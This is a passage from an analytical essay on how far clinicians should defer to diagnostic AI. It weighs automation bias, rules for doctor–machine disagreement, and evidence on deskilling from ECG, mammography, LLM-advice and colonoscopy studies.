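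The rival view is that the radiologist should treat the software's verdict as strong evidence and weigh it with the rest of her evidence. In the example above, the software was right in 180 of the 260 disagreements, or 69%. Both views imply that she should follow the software if she has to choose now. But if she disregards her own reading she will be 90% confident, and if she counts it she will be 69% confident, which might be low enough to justify a biopsy or another scan first. Her reading can also change which verdict she should accept. Suppose she is right 95% of the time about one unusual type of nodule, while the software is still right 90% of the time. When they disagree about such a nodule, the software is right only 32% of the time. So the rival view seems better, provided that she knows roughly how accurate she is.

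Discarding one's own evidence also makes it hard to notice that the machine has broken down. *Erroneous computer-based interpretations of atrial fibrillation and atrial flutter* (Lindow, Kron and colleagues, 2019) includes an electrocardiogram (ECG), a recording of the heart's electrical activity, that a computer had labelled as atrial flutter, a disorder of heart rhythm. The patient had been moving their left leg. The supposed flutter did not appear in lead I, a channel that compares only the two arms, so a doctor who looked could tell that the program had mistaken leg movement for flutter. A defender of Raz's view could reply that the program has authority only under normal conditions, but the doctor has to look at the recording to find out whether conditions are normal.

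Pozzi and colleagues object more broadly to treating machines as authorities. They think published claims that machines outperform doctors are often inflated. They also argue that a machine's output usually has to be combined with other information about the patient, except in stand-alone uses such as screening photographs for diabetic eye disease. The second objection holds up better, since it would apply even to a very accurate machine that was given only the scan.

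A machine's track record can justify deferring to it if the record comes from similar patients and equipment and the clinician has no evidence the machine didn't have. The record also has to cover the particular answer the machine gave. In Lindow and colleagues' study, the same program was wrong in 7% of the cases where it reported atrial fibrillation and 34% of those where it reported atrial flutter. A doctor could reasonably trust a report of fibrillation and double-check one of flutter, but she could not have known to do this from the program's overall error rate of 9%.

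### Rules for disagreement

Laws and professional guidelines often require that a clinician be able to override the machine. Pozzi and colleagues complain that these rules rarely specify when the clinician should override it, so a doctor who dislikes algorithms could ignore a reliable one and still comply. They add that hardly anyone has studied patients harmed because a clinician overruled a correct machine.

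In 2022, Kempt and Nagel proposed a "rule of disagreement". As Pozzi and colleagues present it, the physician makes an initial diagnosis, and if an autonomous diagnostic system contradicts it, a second physician must give an opinion. Kempt and Nagel want a person to give this opinion because two doctors can exchange reasons and share responsibility for the result, whereas a doctor and a machine can do neither. The review *Physicians’ required competencies in AI-assisted clinical settings* also notes that doctors explain themselves to each other and may find each other's blind spots, but that it is unclear how much weight an algorithm's disagreement should carry.

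This contrast is less sharp than it was, because a language model can produce an argument for its diagnosis on request. A doctor can test that argument against the patient's findings, whether or not the model used it to reach the diagnosis. The model still cannot share responsibility.

The rule assumes the physician has reached a diagnosis before the comparison, which is one of its merits. In the interviews for *Nothing works without the doctor*, many physicians who had tried a decision support system preferred to work this way, completing their own assessment and then using the system to question it. When they could no longer follow the system's rationale, they often went back to their own view.

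Requiring a second opinion when doctor and machine disagree has practical drawbacks. Pozzi and colleagues point out that a clot in the lung may not leave time for one, and that the second physician might recommend a third treatment. *Is accuracy enough?* (Dunker, Bergsjø and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 64 staff at Norwegian laboratories that test nerve and brain function, in which 52% were concerned about extra work, for example when AI and clinician disagree. A more serious weakness is that the rule doesn't call for a second opinion when doctor and machine agree, although both can be wrong. Pozzi and colleagues adopt the term "false confirmation" for this.

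One proposal is to have no standard rule for when to follow the machine. In its example, a 75-year-old has a small clot in the lung, kidney disease and a history of bleeding from the gut. A machine recommends a full dose of anticoagulants, drugs that prevent clots but make bleeding more likely. Dr Parker, who has heard the patient's worries about these drugs, prefers to monitor without treating. The disagreement might be about the evidence, how much weight to give it, or which risk matters more to this patient. Dr Parker could settle on a short course of the drug, which neither she nor the machine had first suggested.

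The example works because there is a middle course and the doctor knows something the machine does not. Neither is true when the question is whether an ECG shows atrial fibrillation. The proposal also fails to tell clinicians when to defer to the machine, which is its own criticism of the override guidelines. It works best for treatment decisions, where a more accurate machine could still be wrong about what the patient wants.

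### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine's advice, or on the absence of an alarm, when available evidence shows the machine is wrong. Researchers first described it in aviation. It leads to errors of commission, in which someone acts on wrong advice, and errors of omission, in which someone fails to act because the machine raised no alarm. For example, a doctor might start an anticoagulant because the printout reads "atrial fibrillation", although the recording shows a normal rhythm with a few early beats, or an endoscopist might pass over a visible polyp because no box appeared around it.

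Following wrong advice is bias only if the clinician could have seen the error from the available evidence. An experiment therefore cannot demonstrate bias just by showing that people do worse when the advice is wrong. The radiologist who always defers to the software gives up a right answer in 80 of 1,000 cases but gains one in 180 others. A researcher who tested her only on the 80 would conclude that the software had harmed her judgement. A fair test would measure how clinicians do with right advice, with wrong advice and with none, and then take into account how often the machine errs in practice.

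### Electrocardiograms and mammograms

Computers have interpreted ECGs for decades. Lindow and colleagues describe a 2003 experiment by Tsai and colleagues in which doctors training in internal medicine read two equally difficult sets of ECGs. One group saw the computer's interpretations for the first set only, and the other group saw them for the second set only. Two cardiologists decided when the computer was right. Seeing the computer's interpretation raised the doctors' accuracy from 53% to 68% when it was right, and lowered their accuracy from 57% to 48% when it was wrong.

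Taken at face value, these figures support using the computer. If it were wrong in one case out of ten, the doctors would read 66% of ECGs correctly with it and 53% without it. They would do better alone only if it were wrong in more than five cases out of eight. Wrong answers misled the doctors, but on average their patients would still have been better off. In an earlier study with simulated cases, Hillson and colleagues also found that computer readings made primary care physicians faster and more accurate overall. But on the two ECGs where the computer got the rhythm wrong, only 24% and 10% of the physicians corrected it.

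Lindow and colleagues measured how often family doctors corrected a computer program's ECG errors in routine care. They collected every ECG from 31 Swedish health centres in which the program had reported atrial fibrillation or flutter over six months of 2016, kept one per patient, and had experts reread all 988. The program had been wrong in 89. For 77 of these, the patient's notes recorded the family doctor's interpretation, and the doctor had corrected the program in 41 (53%). Twelve patients started anticoagulants they did not need, though none had a major bleed.

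The 53% catch rate does not measure automation bias, because some of the errors were hard to see and a family doctor who reads few ECGs might have missed them without any printout. The study also can't be used to assess errors of omission, because the sample did not include patients whose arrhythmia the program had missed. The researchers did not report how often doctors rejected a correct reading, so we can't tell whether the doctors' review did more good than harm.

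For *Contrasting attitudes towards current and future artificial intelligence applications*, Hughes-Noehrer, Channer and colleagues (2025) interviewed 23 British clinicians. Several had heard during training that they should ignore the computer's reading of an ECG, but ignoring it is not easy. One junior doctor recalled being "terrified" when a monitor reported a major heart attack that the doctor could not find on the ECG. Yet most of the 23 would follow a future system without an explanation if it were accurate enough, which is reasonable if someone checks its accuracy.

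*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes the best-known recent experiment in mammography, by Dratsch and colleagues (2023). Twenty-seven radiologists assigned 50 mammograms to the standard categories of suspicion for cancer. For each mammogram, they saw a suggested category that they believed came from a new AI product, but the researchers had made up the suggestions. The researchers made the first ten suggestions correct to establish trust, and made 12 of the next 40 wrong. Inexperienced readers rated about 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and about 20% when it was wrong.

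This effect is much larger than the one in the ECG experiment, but the comparison is between right and wrong suggestions, so it doesn't show how well the radiologists would have done without any. The researchers also taught the radiologists to trust the system and then made it wrong in 30% of cases. This fairly represents a machine that fails after a good start, but not one that errs at a steady, known rate.

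### Faulty advice from language models

A language model gives a fluent argument along with its diagnosis, which could make its errors more persuasive. *Trust or Verify?* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) is the protocol for a randomised trial of automation bias among physicians using ChatGPT, and *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* gives the results. The 44 participants were physicians in Pakistan who had taken a 20-hour course on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from GPT-4o or conventional resources. The researchers offered half of the physicians unaltered recommendations and the other half a set with deliberate errors in three of the six.

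| Measure | Unaltered advice | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | 14.0 points |
| Leading diagnosis correct | 90.5% | 76.1% | 18.3 points |

About 70% of participants in both groups consulted ChatGPT, according to the summary in NEJM Clinician. The scores cover all six cases, so if the three intact recommendations helped both groups equally, the loss on the other three was about twice what the table shows. Physicians did considerably worse when the advice was wrong, even though they could choose whether to look at it and had recently taken a course on its weaknesses.

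There was no group without advice, however, so some of the gap may come from physicians with faulty recommendations lacking the help that the others had, rather than from their being misled. Other research suggests that wrong advice does mislead clinicians. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, cites a simulated study of 223 health professionals in which diagnostic accuracy was significantly lower with wrong AI advice than without any.

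The deference argument assumed that clinicians cannot tell when the machine errs. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a similar trial that tried to change this. All 72 physicians could consult ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations, which contained errors in three of the six cases. Half of the physicians also saw the model's accuracy on a benchmark and a red, amber or green light rating for each case, which the researchers derived by averaging the outputs of three other kinds of language model. This group scored 7.6 points higher than the other half (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

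The report of the trial presents the lights as a way to preserve clinical judgement. The lights may have done this by prompting physicians to look harder at doubtful cases. But a physician who dropped a diagnosis only because the light was red had just switched from deferring to one model to deferring to three. That may be good for patients, as long as the models don't make the same mistake, but it isn't evidence that she could have found the error herself.

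None of these physicians found out when the machine was wrong. In practice, clinicians often learn how their patients did, which might correct misplaced trust. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) tested this with 105 physicians, who each treated 60 imaginary patients with an imaginary disease. An AI system had supposedly classified half of the patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and half as having low sensitivity. For each patient, the physician decided whether to give the drug and then saw whether the patient recovered. Whatever the label, 70% of patients who got the drug recovered, compared with 20% of those who did not.

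Physicians gave the drug to 89% of the "high" patients and 56% of the "low" ones. Afterwards they rated its effectiveness at 69.5 out of 100 for the first group and 51 for the second, though the correct answer for both was 50. Their own decisions may have helped to mislead them. Because they withheld an effective drug more often from "low" patients, fewer of these patients recovered, roughly 14 of 30 compared with 19 of 30. To see that the drug was equally effective in both groups, they had to compare only the patients who had received it.

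In a second experiment, with 118 physicians, the drug had no effect, and 70% of patients recovered with or without it. The physicians again treated the "high" group more often, and they rated the drug's effectiveness at 67.6 for that group and 47.2 for the other. The labels caused the difference between the two ratings. Rating the drug far above zero for either group was a separate mistake, which people also make without AI when most patients recover on their own.

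Vinas and colleagues concede that deferring to the system may have been reasonable, because the physicians knew nothing about the disease and doctors learn to respect established classifications. That seems right for the early patients. By the sixtieth, though, each physician had seen how the system performed, and a physician who defers to a system because of its track record should reconsider when that record is bad.

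### What experience changed

In Dratsch and colleagues' experiment, more experienced radiologists corrected a larger share of the wrong suggestions, but even the most experienced group corrected fewer than half. The ECG studies show a similar pattern across settings. Lindow and colleagues compare their result with those of two hospital studies, by Bogun and colleagues and by Hwan Bae and colleagues, in which doctors corrected most of the computer's errors.

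| Who read the test | Machine's wrong answers corrected |
|---|---|
| Mammograms, inexperienced radiologists | 19.8% |
| Mammograms, moderately experienced | 24.8% |
| Mammograms, very experienced | 45.5% |
| ECGs, Swedish family doctors | 53% |
| ECGs, hospital doctors (Bogun) | 76% |
| ECGs, hospital doctors (Hwan Bae) | 85% |

Only the mammogram rows come from a single experiment, and the hospitals used other programs, whose errors may have been easier to spot. The Swedish family doctors asked a cardiologist about the ECG in nine of the cases, and the cardiologist found the error every time. That is encouraging for Kempt and Nagel's second-opinion rule, but the family doctors must have had some reason to ask. The rule would not have required a second opinion on the 36 errors that they accepted.

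Experienced clinicians also gain less from good advice, because they would more often have been right without it. Jackson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, reviewed 45 studies and found that experienced clinicians may benefit less from AI support, although the results were inconsistent. They recommend that researchers aim for "appropriate trust", which means relying on the machine only when its advice warrants it. They also found that explanations can increase trust in wrong advice, which a later section discusses. Experience gives only partial protection against wrong advice, and that protection comes from skills these doctors mostly acquired without AI, so doctors who train with AI may not develop it.

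### A thousand cases

An invented example shows the combined effect of catching a machine's errors and overruling its right answers. The machine answers yes or no in 1,000 cases and is right in 900. Three clinicians review its answers. One checks each case carefully, one mostly defers, and one checks as often as the first but has lost some of her skill.

| | Checks | Mostly defers | Checks with faded skill |
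|---|---|---|---|
| Machine's 100 errors: corrected | 60 | 10 | 30 |
| Machine's 900 right answers: overturned | 45 | 5 | 45 |
| Final answers right | 915 | 905 | 885 |
| Cases where clinician and machine agree | 895 | 985 | 925 |
| Agreed answers that are right | 95.5% | 90.9% | 92.4% |

The first clinician corrects 60 of the machine's 100 errors and overturns 45 of its right answers, so 915 patients get the right answer, compared with 900 from the machine alone. The second corrects 10 errors and overturns 5 right answers, which leaves 905. The third corrects 30 errors but overturns 45 right answers, which leaves 885, so her patients would do better if she approved everything unread. She catches three times as many errors as the second clinician but gets worse results, so a catch rate has to be judged together with the number of right answers overturned.

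A clinician's review helps if it corrects more wrong answers than it overturns right ones. A machine that is right nine times out of ten gives nine right answers for every wrong one, so the share of wrong answers the clinician corrects must be more than nine times the share of right answers they overturn. The first clinician meets this condition by correcting 60% of the wrong answers and overturning 5% of the right ones. The third also overturns 5% but corrects only 30%, which is too few for the review to help.

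The required ratio rises as machines improve. If the machine were right in 950 cases and the first clinician kept the same two rates, she would correct 30 errors and overturn about 48 right answers. Her review would then add more errors than it removed, even though her skill had not changed. She could avoid this by overruling the machine only when her evidence was very strong, but she would need to know how much the machine had improved. The calculation also treats all mistakes as equal. A clinician who catches cancers but orders some unnecessary biopsies may be worth having even if she gets fewer cases right than the machine.

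### What agreement tells an outsider

Suppose a surgeon sees only that the clinician and the machine agreed. Before the review, she could be 90% confident in the machine's answer. If the first clinician agreed, the answer is right in 855 of 895 cases, or 95.5%, so the risk of error has fallen by more than half. If the second clinician agreed, it is right in 895 of 985 cases, or 90.9%, so the surgeon has little more reason to trust the answer than she had before the review.

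The clinician with faded skill falls between them, at 92.4%, although her final answers are the worst of the three. She does harm because she has the last word when she disagrees, and she is right in only 30 of her 75 disagreements. Under Kempt and Nagel's rule, those 75 cases would go to another physician. If that physician were always right, the final number of correct answers would be 960 for the clinician who checks, 930 for the one with faded skill and 910 for the one who mostly defers. Real second opinions are less reliable, but the order would stay the same if the second physician were right in only 80% of the disputed cases. A doctor who is no longer good enough to overrule the machine can still usefully find cases for someone else to review, as long as she forms her own view.

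A hospital can't see any of this in its routine records, which show only how often each clinician agrees with the machine (89.5%, 98.5% and 92.5% of the time). The clinician with the highest figure is the one whose agreement adds least, though a manager might take that figure as a sign that the system was working well. To tell the three clinicians apart, the hospital would have to follow up enough patients to learn which answers were wrong, or slip cases with known answers into the clinicians' work.

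## Loss of skill in practising clinicians

Deskilling is the loss, through disuse, of a skill a clinician once had. It would produce more clinicians like the one whose skill had faded in the example of a thousand cases. Few researchers have measured how qualified doctors perform when a machine they are used to is switched off. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* found direct evidence of deskilling in only one study, the Polish colonoscopy study mentioned earlier. Researchers in Japan and Norway have since reported different results.

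### How a skill might fade

A colonoscopy is largely a search for adenomas, growths in the bowel lining that can turn into cancer and that the doctor can usually remove during the procedure. Suppose an endoscopist has searched unaided for twenty years when her clinic installs a detector that draws boxes around possible growths. She now gets less practice at finding growths herself, because the box often appears before she has picked the growth out from the folds around it.

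A clinician's attention may also change, because she has less reason to keep scanning the whole picture if she expects a detector to draw a box around any polyp. *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Zhou, 2025) describes an experiment by Troya and colleagues in which viewers' eyes travelled a significantly shorter distance over colonoscopy videos when a detector was running.

An endoscopist who misses an adenoma usually never finds out. The review *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer* cites a meta-analysis in which endoscopists missed 35.3% of adenomas without AI and 16.1% with it. An AI detector could help an endoscopist learn from her mistakes by drawing a box around a growth she has already passed over. But if the box appears immediately, she cannot tell whether she would have found the growth herself.

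Attention can change on the first day, whereas a lack of practice or feedback should take months or years to have a noticeable effect. This difference matters when interpreting the Polish result.

Deskilling is easy to confuse with automation bias. Germenis notes that some writers use "deskilling" for both loss of skill through disuse and distorted judgement, such as when a clinician drops a correct diagnosis because of a misleading prompt. A doctor whose unaided skill is intact can make that mistake, so to detect deskilling, researchers have to measure how doctors perform without the machine.

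Different skills may also fade at different rates. An endoscopist steers the instrument round the bowel, spots growths and decides what to do about them. A detector takes over only part of the spotting. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) cites research by Casner and colleagues, who found that automation left pilots' manual flying skills largely intact but weakened their ability to keep track of the situation, diagnose faults and decide what to do next. Margondai and colleagues also point out that older tools have had mixed effects. Habitual users of satellite navigation showed a steeper decline in spatial memory over three years, but calculators improved students' skills in meta-analyses of 79 and 54 classroom studies.

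### The Polish colonoscopy study

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) used records from four Polish clinics that introduced a detector in late 2021 as part of a randomised trial. The detector then switched on automatically on some dates and not others, so the same doctors worked both with and without it. The researchers compared colonoscopies from about three months before the detector arrived with colonoscopies done without it in the three months after. They left out the first 100 colonoscopies at each clinic after the change, to give the doctors time to get used to the system.

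All 19 endoscopists had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged nearly 28 years of experience. The main measure was the adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor found at least one adenoma or cancer.

| Colonoscopies | Number | At least one adenoma or cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Before AI arrived | 795 | 226 (28.4%) |
| After, with AI off | 648 | 145 (22.4%) |
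| After, with AI on | 734 | 186 (25.3%) |

Without AI, detection fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, a drop of 6.0 percentage points, or about a fifth. How much of this could be chance depends on the variance of each rate, p(1 − p)/n, which is 0.284 × 0.716 / 795 for the first period and 0.224 × 0.776 / 648 for the second. The square root of their sum is the standard error of the difference, 0.0229 or 2.3 points, and 1.96 times that is about 4.5. With unrounded figures, the 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of 10.5 points to a fall of 1.6, the same interval that Budzyń and colleagues report.

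That calculation treats 1,443 patients as 1,443 separate pieces of evidence, although only 19 doctors examined them. Some doctors always find more adenomas than others, but this matters little because the same doctors appear on both sides of the comparison. Budzyń and colleagues also ran a regression that gave each doctor a separate baseline and adjusted for patients' age and sex. In that regression, the odds of finding an adenoma after AI arrived were 0.69 times the earlier odds (95% CI 0.53 to 0.89). But doctors may also have reacted to AI differently from one another, in which case the evidence about a typical reaction comes from a sample of 19.

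Suppose the true changes varied between doctors with a standard deviation of 10 points. With 19 doctors, this introduces an error of 10/√19, or 2.3 points, alongside the existing error of 2.3 points. The combined error is 3.2 points, and the interval runs from a fall of 12.4 points to a rise of 0.3. If the standard deviation were 5 points, the interval would run from a fall of 11.1 points to a fall of 1.0, and would still exclude zero.

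The real spread was probably not small, though it is hard to estimate because some of the doctors did few colonoscopies. Among the 14 men, detection fell from 25.2% to 22.4%, which could easily be chance. Among the five women, it fell from 37.5% to 22.4%. These five doctors did about a quarter of the unaided colonoscopies and account for roughly two-thirds of the overall fall.

The detection rate for colonoscopies with AI on is also puzzling. In a meta-analysis of 20 trials that Budzyń and colleagues cite, AI raised detection by 8.1 points. In the Polish clinics, detection with AI was three points lower than it had been before AI arrived, though that difference could be due to chance. Perhaps the doctors had become less careful both with and without AI, and the AI made up for only part of the loss. Or perhaps patients in early 2022 had fewer adenomas to find, which would have lowered both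 rates, and deskilling would explain less of the fall in detection without AI.

Budzyń and colleagues also conclude that if exposure to AI makes doctors perform worse without it, the unaided groups in earlier trials may have done unusually badly, and those trials would have overstated the benefit of AI. Zhou thinks this is hard to support without checking whether the doctors in each trial's unaided group had used AI before.

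### Objections and replies

In an interview in The Hospitalist, Budzyń and Romańczyk said the fall "points to a genuine change in behavior". According to Margondai and colleagues, Ahmad's commentary in the same journal as the study described the result as the first real-world clinical evidence consistent with deskilling by AI. However, Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London, quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), warned against concluding that AI alone was responsible.

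The study had no comparison group of doctors who carried on without AI, so anything else that changed that winter could have caused the fall. Budzyń and colleagues accept that the design is open to bias, but say that they adjusted for known differences and that doctors this experienced are unlikely to change much over a few months for other reasons. The short period makes a gradual drift in skill unlikely, but it does not rule out a sudden change in the mix of patients.

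Patients in the second period were slightly younger than those in the first (median age 59, against 62). More of them were men (45.4%, against 38.0%), and more had sedation. Budzyń and colleagues point out that having more men and more sedation should have raised the detection rate. But younger patients have fewer adenomas, and in this study patients aged 60 or older had more than three times the odds of having one found. The regression adjusted for age only by whether patients were 60 or older, and the clinics had not recorded a reason for 37% of the colonoscopies. Zhou expects some confounding to remain, and adds that the paper does not make clear whether the researchers had randomised all the patients in the second AI-off group.

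The clinics also did more diagnostic colonoscopies in the second period (1,382 compared with 795), and hurried doctors may find less. Budzyń and colleagues explain that Poland suspended its national screening programme on 1 January 2022, which left the clinics free to take more patients from their waiting lists. They concede that this could have affected the result. The figures probably exaggerate the extra work, because they leave out the screening colonoscopies that the clinics had stopped doing. The greater problem may be that patients from a waiting list differ from those a clinic sees promptly.

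The records Budzyń and colleagues used did not include withdrawal time, the minutes a doctor spends inspecting the bowel while pulling the instrument back. Withdrawal time strongly affects how much a doctor finds. Without it, the researchers could not tell whether doctors were searching less well or just for less time, a limitation they acknowledge. If the doctors had sped up, it would still matter whether they did so because they had come to rely on AI or because they had many patients waiting.

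Margondai and colleagues also object that the secondary outcomes did not decline significantly, which they find difficult to reconcile with a real loss of skill. The mean number of adenomas found per colonoscopy fell from 0.54 to 0.43, and the 95% interval for the difference just included zero. But this fall of about 20% is almost the same proportion as the fall in the detection rate, so it hardly counts against the main result. The number of advanced adenomas, the kind most likely to become cancer, stayed level at about 0.06 per colonoscopy, but they were so rare that the study could have missed a fall of nearly half.

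One secondary figure raises some doubt. Among patients with at least one adenoma, the mean number found was 1.91 before and 1.92 after. If doctors had begun to miss adenomas at random, they would have missed some in patients who had several, and this mean should have fallen. It would have stayed the same if fewer patients had adenomas. This is only a hint, because the interval around the difference is wide enough to include a drop of a third of an adenoma.

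Budzyń and colleagues raise another possibility themselves. The fall was largest in the clinics that had started highest.

| Clinic | Before AI | After, with AI off | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centre 1 | 29.4% | 21.0% | −8.4 points |
| Centre 2 | 21.7% | 20.9% | −0.8 points |
| Centre 3 | 39.7% | 27.6% | −12.1 points |
| Centre 4 | 22.9% | 19.0% | −3.8 points |

The researchers suggest that doctors who find more have more to lose, but add that the large falls could be regression to the mean. A clinic that has three unusually good months by chance will usually do worse in the next three, regardless of its equipment. Regression to the mean can explain why Centre 3 fell further than Centre 2. It less easily explains why all four fell, unless the clinics shared a run of good luck at the start of the study.

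### Lost skill or reduced attention

Even if AI did cause the fall, disuse is an unlikely explanation. The doctors did 648 unaided colonoscopies in the second period, not many fewer than the 795 in the first. Someone with 28 years' experience is unlikely to forget what an adenoma looks like after three months of using a detector about half the time. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors who rely on AI become less motivated, less focused and less responsible when they decide without it. They cite an experiment with mammograms in which physicians detected significantly less when they expected AI support. If so, the doctors could still have found the adenomas if they had searched as they used to.

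Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) propose the term "skill reallocation" in one of several letters the journal printed about the study, which shares the study's title, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*. They argue that when a tool reliably takes over part of a task, clinicians practise that part less and focus more on other parts. An endoscopist who no longer has to watch every frame for growths might take more care to expose the whole bowel lining, including the parts hidden behind folds. They regard this as harmless as long as hospitals preserve the skills doctors need when the machine fails, partly through regular sessions with the AI off.

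This is plausible, but the Polish figures give it little support. If the doctors had used their spare attention well, detection with AI on should have been higher than before AI, and it was not. The study did not measure how well doctors exposed the bowel lining, so an improvement there could have gone unnoticed.

In another letter, Levartovsky and Kopylov worry that endoscopists are starting to look for the AI's markings instead of the growths. They add that viewers in Troya and colleagues' experiment more often mistook normal lining for polyps when they had AI. They also point to sessile serrated lesions, flat growths that the Polish study did not count in its detection rate. Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori agree in their reply that the effect could be larger for these lesions, because finding them takes more mental effort. They call the study "hypothesis-generating" and say that trials must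 now establish whether the effect is genuine. Two of the three had been less cautious in the interview.

### Results from Japan and Norway

*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) followed endoscopists at one Japanese hospital for three years from January 2021. The hospital had AI detectors in half of its endoscopy rooms, so doctors regularly worked both with and without AI. From nearly 19,000 patients, the researchers matched 2,356 examined with AI to 2,356 examined without it. They grouped doctors by whether they had found adenomas in at least 25% of patients before AI arrived, and kept a running tally of how far each group departed from its expected detection rate. Results without AI improved over the three years in the group that had started at 25% or above, and did not change significantly in the group that had started below 25%.

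The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* called this reassuring, but noted that the study covered a single hospital and that some of the researchers had helped develop the detector. It also said that the fall in Poland occurred especially among less experienced endoscopists, which is wrong because the Polish study included no inexperienced endoscopists.

The Japanese study is weaker evidence against deskilling than it looks. Doctors can improve over three years for many reasons, and the study had no comparison group of colleagues who never used AI, so we can't tell whether these doctors would have improved more without it. AI use could have caused a small loss of skill that was masked by a larger gain from other causes. The study is still evidence against the idea that unaided detection must keep falling for as long as doctors alternate between working with and without AI.

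In *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), Henry and East noted that in the same data, doctors had found more cancers and more high-grade adenomas without AI than with it, and suggested that boxes around trivial growths might distract doctors from serious ones. Okumura and colleagues answered in *Reply to Henry and East* that the numbers were small: 31 cancers without AI and 16 with it, and 79 high-grade adenomas without AI and 72 with it. In groups of equal size, the difference in adenomas is negligible. The difference in cancers would arise by chance about one time in 25, but the cancers averaged two centimetres across, and a distracting box is unlikely to make a doctor miss something that large. Okumura and colleagues think unmeasured differences between the patients are a likelier cause.

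The Norwegian trial is the closest thing so far to a proper test. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies in three phases: before AI, with AI, and after its removal. (Yuichi Mori also co-wrote the Polish study.) Each doctor aimed for at least 100 colonoscopies in each phase. The researchers recorded the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more. They had expected AI to raise this share and the improvement to last after the AI was removed.

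Among the six experienced doctors, the rate was 28.3% before AI, 26.7% with it and 27.2% afterwards. Three of them did better after AI than before and three did worse. Among the seven less experienced doctors, the rate rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI, then fell to 36.3% afterwards. After adjustment for the patients' characteristics, their rates before and after AI did not differ. Pedersen and colleagues concluded that they had observed neither deskilling nor lasting improvement.

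Pedersen and colleagues suggest a reason for the different result in Poland. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days when researchers measured their unaided work, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. A habit of waiting for the detector's box might carry over from one day to the next but disappear a few weeks after the detector is removed. If so, the Polish doctors' problem was attention, and they would have recovered without retraining. Researchers could test this by measuring unaided detection each week after removing a detector.

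There are two other possible explanations. The first is that, unlike the Polish doctors, the experienced Norwegians found no more with AI than without it, and Pedersen and colleagues suspect that some disliked the software or were reluctant to use it. Doctors who ignore the software's boxes are unlikely to become dependent on them. The second is that the Polish rate counted adenomas of any size, while the Norwegian rate excluded those smaller than 5 mm. If AI makes doctors overlook mainly tiny growths, the Polish rate would fall and the Norwegian one would hardly change.

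The two results may not conflict. Among the experienced Norwegians, the odds of finding a polyp after AI were 0.93 times what they had been before, with an interval from 0.76 to 1.12. The Polish interval, from 0.53 to 0.89, overlaps with this one, and a true ratio of 0.8, or a fall of about four percentage points, is compatible with both. Together, the studies make a permanent loss as large as the Polish figure look unlikely in experienced endoscopists, but a smaller or temporary loss remains quite possible.

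### What the endoscopists were not asked

All three studies measured only how well doctors could find growths on a screen without help from AI. An endoscopist can have this visual skill without being able to explain it. The researchers did not ask the doctors why they thought something was an adenoma or why they had agreed with a box, and did not draw boxes around normal tissue to see whether the doctors would object. The studies therefore do not show whether AI affects doctors' ability to give reasons or how often they catch its mistakes.

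Those abilities might well hold up better, because an endoscopist who finds a growth, with or without a box, still gets practice in judging what it is, deciding whether to remove it and describing it in the report. Or they might fade faster, if doctors are like pilots, who in Casner and colleagues' research kept their manual skills but became worse at diagnosing faults. The evidence from aviation is itself mixed. In their reply to the letters, Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori cite a study by Haslbeck and Hoermann in which heavy use of automation had diminished pilots' manual skills as well.

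The nearest comparison for diagnostic reasoning in general medicine is still the Leeds group's work in the 1970s, when doctors' unaided accuracy rose with computer feedback and fell again when the feedback stopped. Those doctors recorded their own diagnosis for each patient. A doctor who starts from a language model's list of diagnoses may have none of her own to compare with the outcome, so she may never find out that her judgement has worsened.

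### When the disease categories change

Germenis argues that doctors can retain everything they learned and still find that it no longer fits what they have to judge, a failure Germenis calls ontological deskilling. Doctors build their expertise on disease categories, and precision medicine, which groups patients by molecular markers or predicted risk to choose their treatment, keeps rearranging those categories. Practice with the AI off would not help with this kind of failure.

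Doctors used to class breast cancer as one disease, defined by the organ it grew in. Oncologists now divide it into molecular subtypes with different outlooks and treatments. By contrast, mutations in a single gene, LMNA, can cause a muscular dystrophy, a heart muscle disease and some premature ageing syndromes, which doctors had learned as unrelated conditions. Some cancer drugs now target a molecular alteration regardless of the organ where the tumour started.

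Germenis's most telling example is minimal residual disease. After treatment for a blood cancer, a patient may be in remission by every conventional test while a very sensitive molecular test still detects traces of malignant material. The doctor has to decide whether this is present disease, a risk of future disease or a reason to restart treatment. Experience in recognising relapse does not settle the question, because the patient has none of the signs doctors learned to look for.

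"Deskilling" seems the wrong word for these examples, since the doctor has lost nothing. A sceptic would say that medicine is just moving on, and that a haematologist who learns what the test predicts has caught up. Germenis replies that new facts alone are not enough, because doctors must now combine different kinds of object, such as a diagnosis, a mutation and a risk score, each supported by its own kind of evidence. This account cannot explain the fall in Poland, because what counted as an adenoma did not change between September 2021 and March 2022. Germenis offers no measurements, and presents the idea as a way of noticing a problem that others could study, for instance in the meetings where specialists decide what a tumour's mutations mean for treatment.

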